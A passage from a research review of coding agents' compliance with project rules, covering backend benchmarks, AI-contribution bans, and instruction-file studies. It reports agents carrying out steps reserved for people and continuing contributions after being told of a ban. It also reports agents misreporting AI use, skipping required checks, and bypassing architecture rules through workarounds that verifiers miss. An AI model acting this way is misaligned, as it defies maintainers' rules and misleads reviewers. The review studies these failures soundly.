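The choice of framework mattered about as much as the structural rules. Across all levels, three models averaged 51% with Express, 51% with Koa and 49% with Flask, but 25% with Django, 24% with FastAPI and 19% with Hono. Dente and colleagues think the models do better with Express, Koa and Flask because programmers state almost everything explicitly in those frameworks. Django relies on conventions, such as finding certain files automatically. Hono needs an extra adapter to run on an ordinary server, and the models may have seen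 few examples of it in training.

The researchers did not test these explanations, and some individual scores don't fit the pattern. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 63% with FastAPI in Mini-SWE-Agent and 29% in OpenHands. Still, the averages matter for a company with a list of approved tools, because the same agent may look considerably less able if the list allows Django but not Flask.

To find out why runs failed, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the unsuccessful ones from two models in Mini-SWE-Agent:

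| Main cause | Qwen3-Coder-Next (194 failed runs) | MiniMax-M2.5 (28 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Server did not start properly | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Incomplete program | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Wrong data format | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Agent stuck in a loop | 3.1% | 0% |
| Broken structural rule | 1.0% | 0% |

In a typical logic error, the server started and had the right endpoints but gave wrong answers. Nearly half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors involved the database. Some queries ran but returned the wrong records, and others crashed because the agent misused the ORM. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors came from one Fastify default that rejects a common type of request if its body is empty.

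These are ordinary programming mistakes. The 1.0% for broken rules may be too low, because each run received only one label even though a run could both contain a logic error and break a rule. The behavioural scores are a better check.

### Software that worked but broke a rule

A run that failed a verifier scored zero, but these zeros account for little of the decline. When Dente and colleagues recalculated every score from the behavioural tests alone, the average fall from L0 to L3 was still 28 points. No configuration's score changed by more than 2.7 points at any level, and the scores of GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 did not change at all. Among runs that passed the tests under structural rules, at most 0.7% had failed a verifier.

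Almost all of the 30-point fall therefore comes from backends that did not work. The agents mostly adopted the required database, library and layers, but failed to produce working code with them. This is evidence about their ability to do the task under constraints. Only the few runs that worked but failed a verifier could be evidence of a failure to follow the rules.

If an agent follows the import rule but writes faulty queries, better documentation for the database library would be more likely to help than blocking forbidden imports, which the agent already avoids.

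The low rate of rule-breaking is surprising given that Dang and colleagues found agents violated more than 40% of the applicable policies in existing projects. The kind of rule may explain part of the difference. An agent chooses a database once, at the start, and that choice shapes everything it writes afterwards. A convention about how to write a test comes up repeatedly, and an agent can fail to follow it without affecting the rest of the work.

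The verifiers can also miss violations. The prompt allows only the business-logic layer to use the data-access layer, but the architecture verifier rejects code only when a lower layer imports a higher one. Code that handles a web request could therefore pass while importing the data-access code directly, which is essentially the shortcut behind the invoice button. A program could also pass if it imported SQLAlchemy but sent its own SQL to the database without using it.

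Dente and colleagues point out that missed breaches cannot exaggerate the fall in the score, since detecting them would only lower more runs' scores to zero. However, missed breaches do make the count of broken rules too low, and the true rate could be well above 0.7%.

The failures were probably not caused by impossible rules, since open-source developers have built Conduit with a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an ORM in at least five of the eight frameworks. The researchers created another 20 tasks from those five projects by removing one or more features, such as user comments, and asking the agent to restore them. The missing code ranged from 161 to 2,604 lines.

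GPT-5.2 passed every test on 50% of these tasks with Mini-SWE-Agent and 55% with OpenHands, and no other model reached 50% with either. But the researchers did not run the verifiers on these tasks, so an agent could have ignored the project's layers without penalty. They also had no version of each project without the structure for comparison, and acknowledge that they cannot attribute the difficulty to the rules. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) covers changes to existing code more fully because it reports separate rates for test results and design-rule violations.

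### One architecture in five formats

An agent may fail under a rule because it can't work out a design that satisfies the rule. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) varied how the prompt described an architecture and which model had to build it. The system was a small task-management application with 25 routes (combinations of an address and a type of request) and five services, for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications. The services had to communicate through an event bus, a shared channel on which one service publishes a message and others receive it, instead of calling one another directly.

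This rule creates a design problem when the application has to notify a task's assignee about a new comment. The comment service doesn't have the assignee's identity, and the rule forbids it from getting this from the task service. Some agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved the problem cleanly by having the router, the component that receives each web request, supply the missing information. Others improvised workarounds or silently broke the rule. An agent that lacks the design skill to find the clean solution may only be able to break the rule or leave out the notification.

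Canedo wrote the same architecture in five formats:

- **Prose**, as in an ordinary design document.
- **Diagrams**, written in a text format called Mermaid and accompanied by a numbered list of rules and the reasons for the main decisions.
- **OpenAPI**, added to the diagrams and rules.
- **C4**, a notation that breaks a system into smaller and smaller parts.
- **TypeScript contracts**, which declare in code what each service accepts and returns, plus import rules in a code-like form.

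Six models built the system three times from each format, for a total of 90 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each result from 1 to 10 on architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the rules.

| Model | Average score | Worst format | Best format | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.33 | 8.50 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.08 | 6.58 | 7.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.68 | 6.08 | 6.92 | 0.83 |
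| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.55 | 5.58 | 7.25 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.35 | 5.75 | 6.83 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.07 | 4.50 | 6.92 | 2.42 |

The format made almost no difference to the strongest model and a larger difference to most of the weaker ones, although GPT-5 was slightly more sensitive to format than GPT-5-mini. Most of the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from one unusually low result with TypeScript contracts. Without that result, the difference would be about 1.1.

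Three trials per format is also very few. Claude Haiku 4.5's three attempts with the diagrams scored between 5.50 and 8.00, a spread larger than the gap between its best and worst formats. Canedo reports no significance tests and describes the result as exploratory.

An automatic check found ten rule violations across Claude Haiku 4.5's three trials with prose, with at least one in each, and none in its three trials with TypeScript contracts. The model could evidently produce code that passed the check. Under the 2021 Codex definition, which counts an ability that careful prompting brings out, it was capable of following the rule in the prose trials too.

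However, the contracts also settled part of the design before the agent began, because they listed the information that each service accepts. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have interpreted the prose rule correctly but been unable to design a system around it. If so, the violations under the prose rule reflect a limit on capability in those conditions, even though a reviewer would see only a forbidden import.

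Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar effect, implementing an average of 33% of the required routes from prose and 100% from TypeScript contracts. Its average for each of the five formats was 33%, 67% or 100%, as would happen with three trials per format if the check found either all the routes or none in each trial. The contracts may therefore have helped mainly by prompting the agent to write a router that the check could recognise.

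The automatic checks are weak evidence of good architecture. In three extra trials, Canedo told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which features to build but did not specify an architecture. The model built all the routes and never created an event bus, yet it averaged 96.8% on the automated checks of architectural compliance. The judge's scores averaged 5.08, compared with 8.42 when the model had the prose description.

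The judge also gave a compliance grade of 5 or lower in 11 of the 90 trials where the check found no violations. In some of these, the program passed one service to another at start-up, which let them bypass the event bus without a forbidden import. The verifiers in *Constraint Decay* also rely on patterns in the source code and could miss similar workarounds.

### What better models are likely to fix

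If agents break rules, or fail tasks under them, because they can't design a compliant solution, better models should help. Claude Sonnet 4.6's steady scores across formats support this. But a model that does well without rules will not necessarily do well with them. Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent fell from 86% without structural rules to 46% with all three, while GPT-5-mini in OpenHands fell only from 66% to 52%.

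*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), a general test of instruction-following, measured how quickly performance declines as instructions are added. With each added instruction, the share that Claude 4.7 Opus followed fell to 97.7% of its previous level, compared with about 86% for GPT-5.2 and 72.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those rates, going from one instruction to twelve would leave Claude 4.7 Opus with 77% of its original success rate, GPT-5.2 with 19% and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 3%. Models from the older Llama family also declined slowly, so stronger models are not always better at handling many instructions at once.

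Newer models also struggled to build backends when they could choose the structure themselves. In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents build 56 Python backends and let them choose the framework, storage and internal design. GPT-5.5 passed every test in 55.4% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 58.9%. After the researchers added 640 tests for requirements already in the specification, the figures fell to 28.6% and 17.9%. Many of these backends failed on requirements such as keeping one user's data separate from another's. Removing a project's architecture and database rules would not prevent failures like these.

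Experiments with models from late 2026 also suggest that greater capability cannot fix every failure. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in proposed changes to open-source projects, most of them breaches of project rules. Agents first had to review and correct the changes on their own. In a second set of runs, a commercial checker gave them the location of each breach and the goal of the repair, but no instructions for writing it.

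| Model | Successful repairs alone | Successful repairs with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

For breaches of architecture and process rules alone, the models repaired 5 to 19 of 45 runs without the checker and 35 to 45 with it. Unlike the percentages in the table, these counts do not require the repaired code to compile.

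Claude Fable 5.1, the largest model, did no better alone than Claude Sonnet 5.5, though both could make most of the repairs once told what was wrong. In many of the projects, the relevant rule was not written where the agent would see it, so much of the gap probably comes from missing information, which a better model can't make up for. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the checker, which Wynter's company sells.

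Conduit and the task-management application cannot show how agents cope with a large system that changes over years, because both are small and in nearly all the trials the agent built the application once from an empty directory. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) had agents extend their own programs repeatedly and found that better prompts improved the initial structure but did not stop it from deteriorating. In an established project, the existing code may also contradict the rules. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, found that existing code already broke 33 of 184 written dependency rules on the day developers added them.

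## Contribution rules that agents must find for themselves

In most of the backend experiments, the prompt contained every rule. An agent working on an open-source project usually receives only an issue to fix, and the project's contribution rules may be in files that neither the user nor the harness has provided.

Many projects now have rules about using AI. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a survey of popular projects, such a policy may be in its own file, in a section of the contributing guide (`CONTRIBUTING.md`) or in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. An agent can't guess one project's policy from another's, because some projects require a line in the commit message that credits the AI tool, while others forbid the credit line that some agents add by default. In the survey, 14.9% of the policies ban AI from code contributions altogether.

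An agent cannot satisfy a ban on AI-generated contributions by writing better code. *You can contribute if you* (2026) lists the reasons projects give for such bans. Generated changes take up reviewers' time, and contributors cannot honestly certify the origin of the code. Maintainers also want to discuss a change with someone who understands it, and some reject generative AI on principle.

### How RepoComplianceBench works

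Yang and colleagues built RepoComplianceBench, published in July 2026, to test whether agents find and follow these rules. They read the AI policies of 102 open-source communities, divided them into 455 separate rules and tested four types:

- **Refuse:** the project does not accept AI-generated contributions, so the agent should decline.
- **Disclose:** the contributor must say that AI helped with the work.
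- **Verify:** the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- **Hand over:** a person must carry out a particular step, such as opening the pull request, which is the formal proposal to merge a change.

Disclosure and verification rules add a step to the agent's work. Refusal and hand-over rules are restraint rules, which require the agent to stop, refrain from acting or leave something to a person.

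The benchmark has 106 issues from 49 repositories. All are simple, self-contained defects that developers had recently fixed, and the relevant rule was already in force before the fix. The researchers rebuilt each repository without its later history so that the agent could not look up the answer. The agent then had to fix the issue, commit the change and write a pull request description. It worked under four conditions:

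1. **Untouched repository.** The agent saw the project as any contributor would.
2. **General reminder.** The researchers added one sentence to AGENTS.md, which said that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's AI contribution policy.
3. **Quoted rule.** They added the exact text of the rule to AGENTS.md.
4. **Feedback.** If a run in the untouched repository broke the rule, the agent received one message in the same session that named the clause and asked it to fix its submission. It had no second chance.

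All three harnesses load AGENTS.md at the start, though Claude Code does so through a one-line CLAUDE.md. The agent therefore had the rule in the third condition without looking for it.

A program checked what it could observe directly, such as whether a particular test had run. A language model judged the rest by answering a fixed list of questions and citing evidence from the run for each answer. Partial compliance and uncertain answers counted as failures. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of runs to calibrate the judge, and a later random audit found no errors in its decisions.

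An agent counted as refusing only if it stated that it was declining because the project does not accept AI contributions. It counted as disclosing only if it named the company whose model it was running on. The standard for verification was looser, since running any of the required checks was enough, even if the check failed.

### Agents rarely opened the policy file

The agent opened the relevant policy file in 12 (3.5%) of the 347 unaided runs in which the harness had not already loaded the rule.

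An agent working in the repository of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, can miss half of the project's policy. The refusal and hand-over rules are in AGENTS.md, so the harness loads them. The disclosure and verification rules are in the contributing guide and the pull request template, where a human contributor would normally look before submitting. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that users can add other file names to the list that Codex treats as instructions. Without that setting, the agent has to open the contributing guide itself.

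Maintainers have noticed the same problem. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* describes how the AutoGPT project began putting instructions where agents would see them. The project started with CLAUDE.md files, but Copilot and Codex ignored them, so it moved the instructions to AGENTS.md.

Agents often don't read a project's rules even when told where to find them. Dang and colleagues gave agents the web address of each project's policy documents and told them to read these before starting. In 71.1% of runs, the agent never tried to fetch one. It obtained policy text in only 12.6% of runs, partly because the harness cut off long output. Models differed widely. In the OpenHands harness, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch a document in 75.6% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 3.6%.

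These failures differ from those in the untouched repositories, where nobody had told the agent to look for a policy. Here, the agent ignored a direct instruction to read the rules, and trying to open a web page takes very little skill.

Agents can do much better on real repositories. Glama (2026) reports an experiment in which a maintainer added a note to `CONTRIBUTING.md` inviting automated agents to put three robot emoji in their pull request titles in return for a faster merge. In the first 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emoji. The maintainer estimated that bots had written another eight. If so, about 72% of the bots' pull requests followed the note.

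That is far above 3.5%, but the people who ran those bots may have told them to read the contributing guide. The note also offered a reward for adding three characters to a title, so the result is weak evidence of whether the same agents would have obeyed a ban.

### Compliance with each type of rule

The table gives the percentage of runs that complied with the rule. In the feedback rows, the percentages follow the researchers' definition and include both runs that complied without help and runs that complied after feedback. The brackets show how many of the runs that received feedback then complied.

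| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode | GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | Untouched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Reminder | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| | Quoted rule | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| | Feedback | 13% (4 of 27) | 7% (2 of 30) | 0% (0 of 30) | 23% (7 of 30) |
| **Disclose** | Untouched | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
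| | Reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| | Quoted rule | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | Feedback | 81% (17 of 23) | 55% (11 of 25) | 96% (18 of 19) | 97% (18 of 19) |
| **Verify** | Untouched | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Reminder | 48% | 8% | 84% | 46% |
| | Quoted rule | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | Feedback | 97% (13 of 14) | 100% (27 of 27) | 100% (2 of 2) | 90% (16 of 19) |
| **Hand over** | Untouched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
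| | Feedback | 33% (3 of 9) | 0% (0 of 9) | 0% (0 of 9) | 0% (0 of 10) |

Most figures for the first three rules come from 25 to 30 runs, so a difference of one or two runs means little. The hand-over figures come from only 9 or 10 runs.

Feedback raised verification rates to between 90% and 100%. The change was greatest for GPT-5.3-Codex, which ran a required check in 1 of 25 unaided runs, but in all 27 runs that received feedback, after one message. GPT-5.5's 100% is less informative because only two of its runs needed correcting.

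Quoting the verification rule in a file that the harness loaded made almost no difference. GPT-5.3-Codex still ran a required check in only 2 of 26 runs. Discovery failure cannot explain the other 24, and inability is an unlikely cause, since the same agent ran the checks every time after feedback. The user's request also didn't conflict with running them. These 24 runs are therefore strong evidence of governance deficiency.

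GPT-5.5 ran the checks in 92% of unaided runs, although agents almost never opened the policy. It apparently runs checks by default, and the projects happened to require them. A compliance rate can therefore be high even when the rule has no influence on the agent.

Disclosure improved for three of the four agents when the researchers quoted the rule, and for all four after feedback. GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55%, mainly because it often named the wrong company. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro signed some pull requests as Claude. A model may lack reliable information about which company made it. Yang and colleagues recommend that the harness fill in the name, since it already has that information. They also found that agents ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI, an error that missing vendor information hardly explains.

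### Lack of ability is a poor explanation for the missing refusals

An agent can obey a ban by writing one sentence and leaving the code unchanged. This takes no programming skill, so poor design ability cannot explain a failure to obey, as it might have in the backend results.

The agents never refused when working unaided, but this shows little about their willingness to refuse, because they had seldom read the ban. Even when AGENTS.md quoted the ban, the four agents refused in only 3 of 116 runs, all of them with GPT-5.5. After feedback, the agents withdrew their work in 13 of 117 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so most often, in 7 of 30.

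Claude Sonnet 4.6's seven withdrawals show that it could produce the required response. The feedback had told it which rule applied, so it did not have to recognise the situation for itself. It still kept its contribution in the other 23 runs, and those runs come close to meeting both conditions in the 2021 Codex definition of a misaligned model.

More capable models did no better overall. In the same harness, the stronger GPT-5.5 withdrew after feedback in 0 of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30. Yang and colleagues conclude that greater capability makes agents more resistant to withdrawing, but the results do not show this. Chance could easily produce a difference of two runs, and GPT-5.5 was the only agent that ever refused when it had the quoted ban.

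An agent that sometimes refuses may also show no refusals in a sample this small. If an agent refused 11.6% of the time, about one in 40 sets of 30 runs would still contain no refusals (0.884^30 ≈ 0.025). The researchers therefore treat 11.6% as the upper limit for a result of 0 out of 30. For 0 out of 9, the limit is 33.6%, so the hand-over results are compatible with an agent that defers to a person a third of the time.

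The researchers could not estimate the effects of a reminder or a quotation for the hand-over rule. The run totals suggest that the harness had already loaded nearly all of the hand-over clauses. If so, the agents had the rule in context when they carried out steps reserved for people.

### Reluctance to undo work, or obedience to the user?

Yang and colleagues argue that agents readily follow instructions that extend their work, such as running a test or adding a disclosure, but resist instructions to withdraw a patch, which would discard that work. They suggest that training may be the cause, because it rewards coding agents for completing tasks and perhaps never for deciding to stop.

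When the agents had the quoted ban from the start, they refused the task even less often than they withdrew a patch after feedback. They had no patch to discard at that point, so reluctance to discard work cannot explain why they went ahead. The comparison is imperfect, because a message about a specific violation is harder to overlook than a line in a file, but a general tendency to finish the assigned task fits both results better.

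The timing of a notice may also matter. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested older models. Many agents withdrew from a server when a notice requesting withdrawal appeared before they began. When the notice came mid-task, two OpenAI models never stopped in 40 trials, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

Another possible explanation is that the repository's ban conflicted with the user's request for a fix. Published conventions give the user priority in such a conflict. A guide by Augment Code quotes the line "explicit user chat prompts override everything" from the AGENTS.md specification. A published copy of Codex's built-in prompt, *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, also places direct instructions above those in AGENTS.md, although it may not be the version that Yang and colleagues tested.

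The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), gives no authority by default to text that a model reads through a tool. But a user who asks for a new feature implicitly delegates some authority to files such as AGENTS.md, and the model is expected to follow them. If an instruction in a file might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask the user. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state its assumption prominently.

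On that reading, a sensible agent might fix the bug and warn the user that the project will not accept the patch. A ban on contributions does not stop the user from keeping the fix in a private copy. RepoComplianceBench would score the fix as a violation, even with the warning, if the agent had committed the change and filled in the pull request description. Some of the zeros may therefore be partly due to a strict definition of refusal, though the researchers report that the agents never treated the ban as a reason to stop.

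The conflict with the user should have been weaker after feedback, because the latest message supported the ban and, under the Model Spec, a later instruction overrides an earlier one with the same authority. GPT-5.5 still kept its contribution all 30 times. This is the best evidence that obedience to the user does not fully explain the behaviour, but it is weakened by uncertainty about the message's wording. The paper describes the message in one place as asking the agent to fix its submission and in another as asking it to withdraw. An agent told to fix its submission may try to improve it instead of withdrawing it.

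A more decisive experiment would tell the agent in the original request that declining counts as success if the project bans AI contributions. An agent that still submitted a patch to such a project could not be following the user's wishes.

### What newer models do when they should stop

Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DMAIC-Bench*, ran a similar experiment on 13 newer models, though in industrial data analysis. Each of the 97 tasks contains checks that determine whether the next analysis is valid. For example, if a measuring gauge is too imprecise, the agent should not use its readings to study variation in a product. The researchers created matched cases that differed only in the data, so the agent should continue in some and stop or change course in others.

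With ordinary instructions, the agents decided correctly in 92% of the matched cases where they should have continued and in 19% of those where they should not have. In 174 of the errors, the agent had reported the correct result of the check before running the analysis that the result ruled out. Not every error affected the agent's conclusions, because the scoring counted a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent left it out of its report. Expert reviewers of a smaller sample estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases.

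The researchers then told the agents that justified stopping counted as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or change course rose from 23% to 79%, which suggests that it had previously treated a finished analysis as required. But its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%, so some of the extra stopping was indiscriminate. The other 12 models remained below 50% on decisions to stop or change course, including Claude Fable 5.1, which rose from 17% to 44%. Permission to stop may therefore help some coding agents respect a project's ban, but these models were applying statistical standards, and an explicit ban might have a different effect.

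Dang and colleagues did the closest follow-up on repository rules. Of their eight categories of policy, rules about AI-assisted contributions had the lowest compliance. Agents followed 15% to 21% of these rules when they had to fetch the documents, depending on the harness, and 27% to 31% when they had all the policies in a local file.

The AI category combines disclosure with other duties, so its scores do not measure refusal separately. It also includes rules that an agent cannot satisfy alone. Eighteen of the benchmark's 823 checks require something of a human contributor, such as certifying that they have read and understood the change. Most of the 18 are in the AI category, which has only 37 rules. Part of the low score therefore reflects what an agent cannot do without a person, though it could still stop and ask for one.

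Not all newer agents follow the request when it conflicts with a rule. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four agents in November, including Codex with the model gpt-6.1-sol. A rules file required them to add idempotency keys, which prevent a repeated request from taking effect twice, and also to do exactly what the task asked. On some tasks these rules conflicted, and three agents did what the task asked but Codex did not. Across all four agents, the share of hidden tests passed fell from 98.2% without the file to 90.9% with it, and Codex accounted for most of the fall. Its failures came from only four repositories, too few to establish how often it would make the same choice.

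For now, Yang and colleagues advise projects that want to enforce a ban to do it outside the agent, with an automatic check that blocks the merge, a mandatory human review, or a bot that closes pull requests written by AI. The bot would first have to recognise such pull requests. The robot emoji in Glama's experiment suggest that some agents will identify themselves if a project asks, but the maintainer had promised them a faster merge, and they might not identify themselves if it led to rejection.

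## Project instruction files and what agents' commits show

A project can prevent many discovery failures by putting its rules in an instruction file that the harness loads. In RepoComplianceBench, this made most agents disclose their use of AI more often, but it barely affected their compliance with bans or required checks. The benchmark covered only rules about AI contributions, whereas most instruction files deal mainly with ordinary engineering work.

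### What projects write in instruction files

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) surveyed 22,854 public GitHub repositories in October. Each had at least 1,000 stars and had received changes within the previous 90 days. Of these repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the top directory, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

Language models split the files into 341,852 statements and classified each one. In an average project, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% described the project and 17.6% were references, such as commands or pointers to other documents. The median project had 818 words of instructions, but a tenth of projects had more than 3,000.

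Of the projects with instruction files, 74.4% had rules about code conventions and quality, 72.6% about building and delivering the software, and 67.3% about how the agent should work. The most common narrower subject was checking the work before declaring it finished (49.7%). Many rules were specific. Among files with rules about commit messages, 36.7% required the Conventional Commits format, 7.4% forbade crediting an AI tool in the message, and 3.5% required such credit.

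About 81% of the projects mark at least one rule as mandatory, and 78% prohibit something. However, most instructions are plain commands that don't indicate how binding they are, and 74.0% of directives come without a reason. An agent, or a researcher counting broken rules, often can't tell whether a line about short functions is a requirement or a preference.

Maintainers may not have written all of this text. A third of the projects' instructions contain generated, shared or tool-inserted text, or began in a commit marked as AI-assisted. People or agents later edited 81.8% of them.

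The figures for subject areas are rough. Zarzycki classified 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82% to 83% of cases, but on its subject area in only 43% to 50%.

### Turning an instruction into a test

Voria et al. tested whether agents' real commits follow such instructions. They collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex from 268 public repositories, and matched each commit to the version of the file in force when the agent made it. A small language model then extracted the individual instructions, most of which dropped out before the final test:

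| Stage | Instructions remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidates extracted from the files | 14,902 |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 |
| Also describe a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Also checkable from the files in a commit | 6,552 |
| Have an accepted script that checks them | 4,123 |
| Have at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

The researchers give the example of an instruction to write method names in camelCase, as in `sendInvoice`. It names a concrete action, and anyone can check it by reading the code, so it would be among the 6,552 checkable instructions. It would then go through five steps:

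1. The model that extracted the instruction restates it as a check. Every method name that a commit adds or changes must fit the camelCase pattern.
2. A second model writes ten scripts to perform the check and, separately, ten test cases. Each test case has one invented commit that follows the instruction and one that breaks it.
3. A script qualifies if it judges at least two test cases correctly and another script agrees with it on at least 60% of the cases it passes. If no script qualifies, the instruction drops out.
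4. The study looks for real commits that touch the types of file used in the test cases. If those were all Java files, only commits that touch a Java file are relevant.
5. The script checks each relevant commit. The share that pass is the compliance rate for that instruction.

This process produced accepted scripts for 62.9% of the checkable instructions, but half of those instructions had no relevant commit. A rule about configuration files, for example, can't be tested if the agents changed only source code.

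Requiring that instructions be checkable from a commit also excluded important rules such as "run the linter", which is clear and easy to follow, because the resulting files don't show whether the agent ran it. Instructions about building and running the software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions but only 2.9% of the checkable ones. In Zarzycki's census, the most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it finished, and many rules of that kind can't be checked from a commit either. To test whether agents follow them, researchers have to record the agents' commands, as Yang and colleagues did.

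### Agents followed most instructions either always or never

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but few instructions had a rate near that average. Agents always followed 1,116 of the 2,053 instructions (54.4%), never followed 766 (37.3%), and followed the other 171 (8.3%) some of the time.

Small samples explain part of the split between instructions that agents always followed and those they never followed. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had only one, so the compliance rate for those 540 could only be 0% or 100%. Random lapses still can't explain the pattern. If agents followed every instruction 60% of the time at random, only about 9% of instructions with five commits would be always or never followed (0.6^5 + 0.4^5 ≈ 0.088). Among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were always or never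 followed. A project that checks a few of its rules and finds no violations therefore has little assurance that agents follow the others.

Compliance also varied by subject:

| Subject | Instructions tested | Average compliance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
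| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

The low figures for architecture and development process come from few instructions. Architecture did not differ significantly from any other subject after correction for multiple comparisons. Development process, which includes branching and commit conventions, had significantly lower compliance than build and run, documentation, and implementation details. Those differences lost significance when Voria et al. required at least three relevant commits per instruction, which left only 14 development-process instructions. Average compliance for those 14 was even lower, at 25.0%. The gap may therefore be real, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

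Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than instructions about testing, the only difference between subjects that held at every threshold. The effect was small. If one instruction of each kind were picked at random, the implementation instruction would be 15 percentage points more likely than the testing instruction to have the higher compliance rate.

The architecture figure is much worse than the results from *Constraint Decay*, where agents built backends from an empty directory and rarely broke a structural rule. The agents in the commit study worked in existing projects, whose code may already have broken the rules.

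Copilot had the highest average compliance at 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Its lead over Claude Code held at every commit threshold, but its lead over Codex did not hold once the researchers required at least three commits. The Codex sample had only 117 instructions even before that requirement. The comparison does not adjust for differences in the instructions, so Copilot may have scored higher because its users wrote instructions that were easier to follow.

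### Errors in the measurement

Voria et al. checked 94 of the accepted scripts by hand and found that only 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example as the rule itself, which makes compliance look too low. For instance, if the camelCase instruction gave `getUser` as an example, a faulty script might fail any commit without a method of that name.

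Other errors make compliance look too high. When a commit contained no relevant files, 62.3% of the accepted scripts still marked it as compliant. Filtering by file type should exclude those commits, but a commit that only edits one comment in a Java file would pass the filter and could count as following the camelCase rule.

The scripts also read each changed file in full, because they have no record of which lines the agent changed. If a developer added a method called `send_invoice` to the file years earlier, every later commit to that file could count as a violation by the agent.

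Voria et al. call their violation rate a minimum because lenient scripts can only miss violations. But scripts that are too strict, or that attribute old code to agents, can also count false violations, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere that they cannot estimate the net effect. These errors may also exaggerate the split between 0% and 100%, since a faulty script will often make the same mistake on every commit.

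Even perfect scripts would not show why an agent broke a rule. The three products normally load the instruction file, so discovery failure is less likely than it was for rules in a contributing guide. But the researchers could not rerun the tasks to see whether the agent was able to comply, and their three criteria do not separate mandatory rules from advice. They also had no commits made without the instruction for comparison. Most Java code uses camelCase anyway, so an agent could follow that rule in every commit without having read it.

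### How the wording of a rule affects compliance

Controlled experiments can avoid several of these problems by using an easy instruction that an agent would never follow by accident. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, required agents to put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function they added or changed. The researchers placed this rule at the end of the existing instruction file in 86 tasks from 10 repositories and worded it in four ways:

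- **Direct:** add the comment to every function you add or modify.
- **With a reason:** the same command, plus an explanation that an audit system uses the comment to find functions that agents have touched.
- **Conditional:** if you add or modify a function, add the comment.
- **Prohibitive:** never add or modify a function without the comment.

Each agent attempted every task three times with each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

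| Model and harness | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b in qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied, did significantly worse with the conditional wording than with either the direct wording or the wording that gave a reason. Tsuchida and colleagues measured how consistent each difference was across tasks, on a scale where 0 means neither wording had an advantage and 1 means one wording did better on every task where the results differed. The advantage of direct over conditional wording was 0.65 for Claude Opus 5, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.88 for gpt-oss-120b.

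Giving a reason for an instruction had no consistent effect. It made no difference to Claude Opus 5, lowered compliance by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and tripled it for gpt-oss-120b. If a project's contributors use different agents, wording tuned for one may not suit the others.

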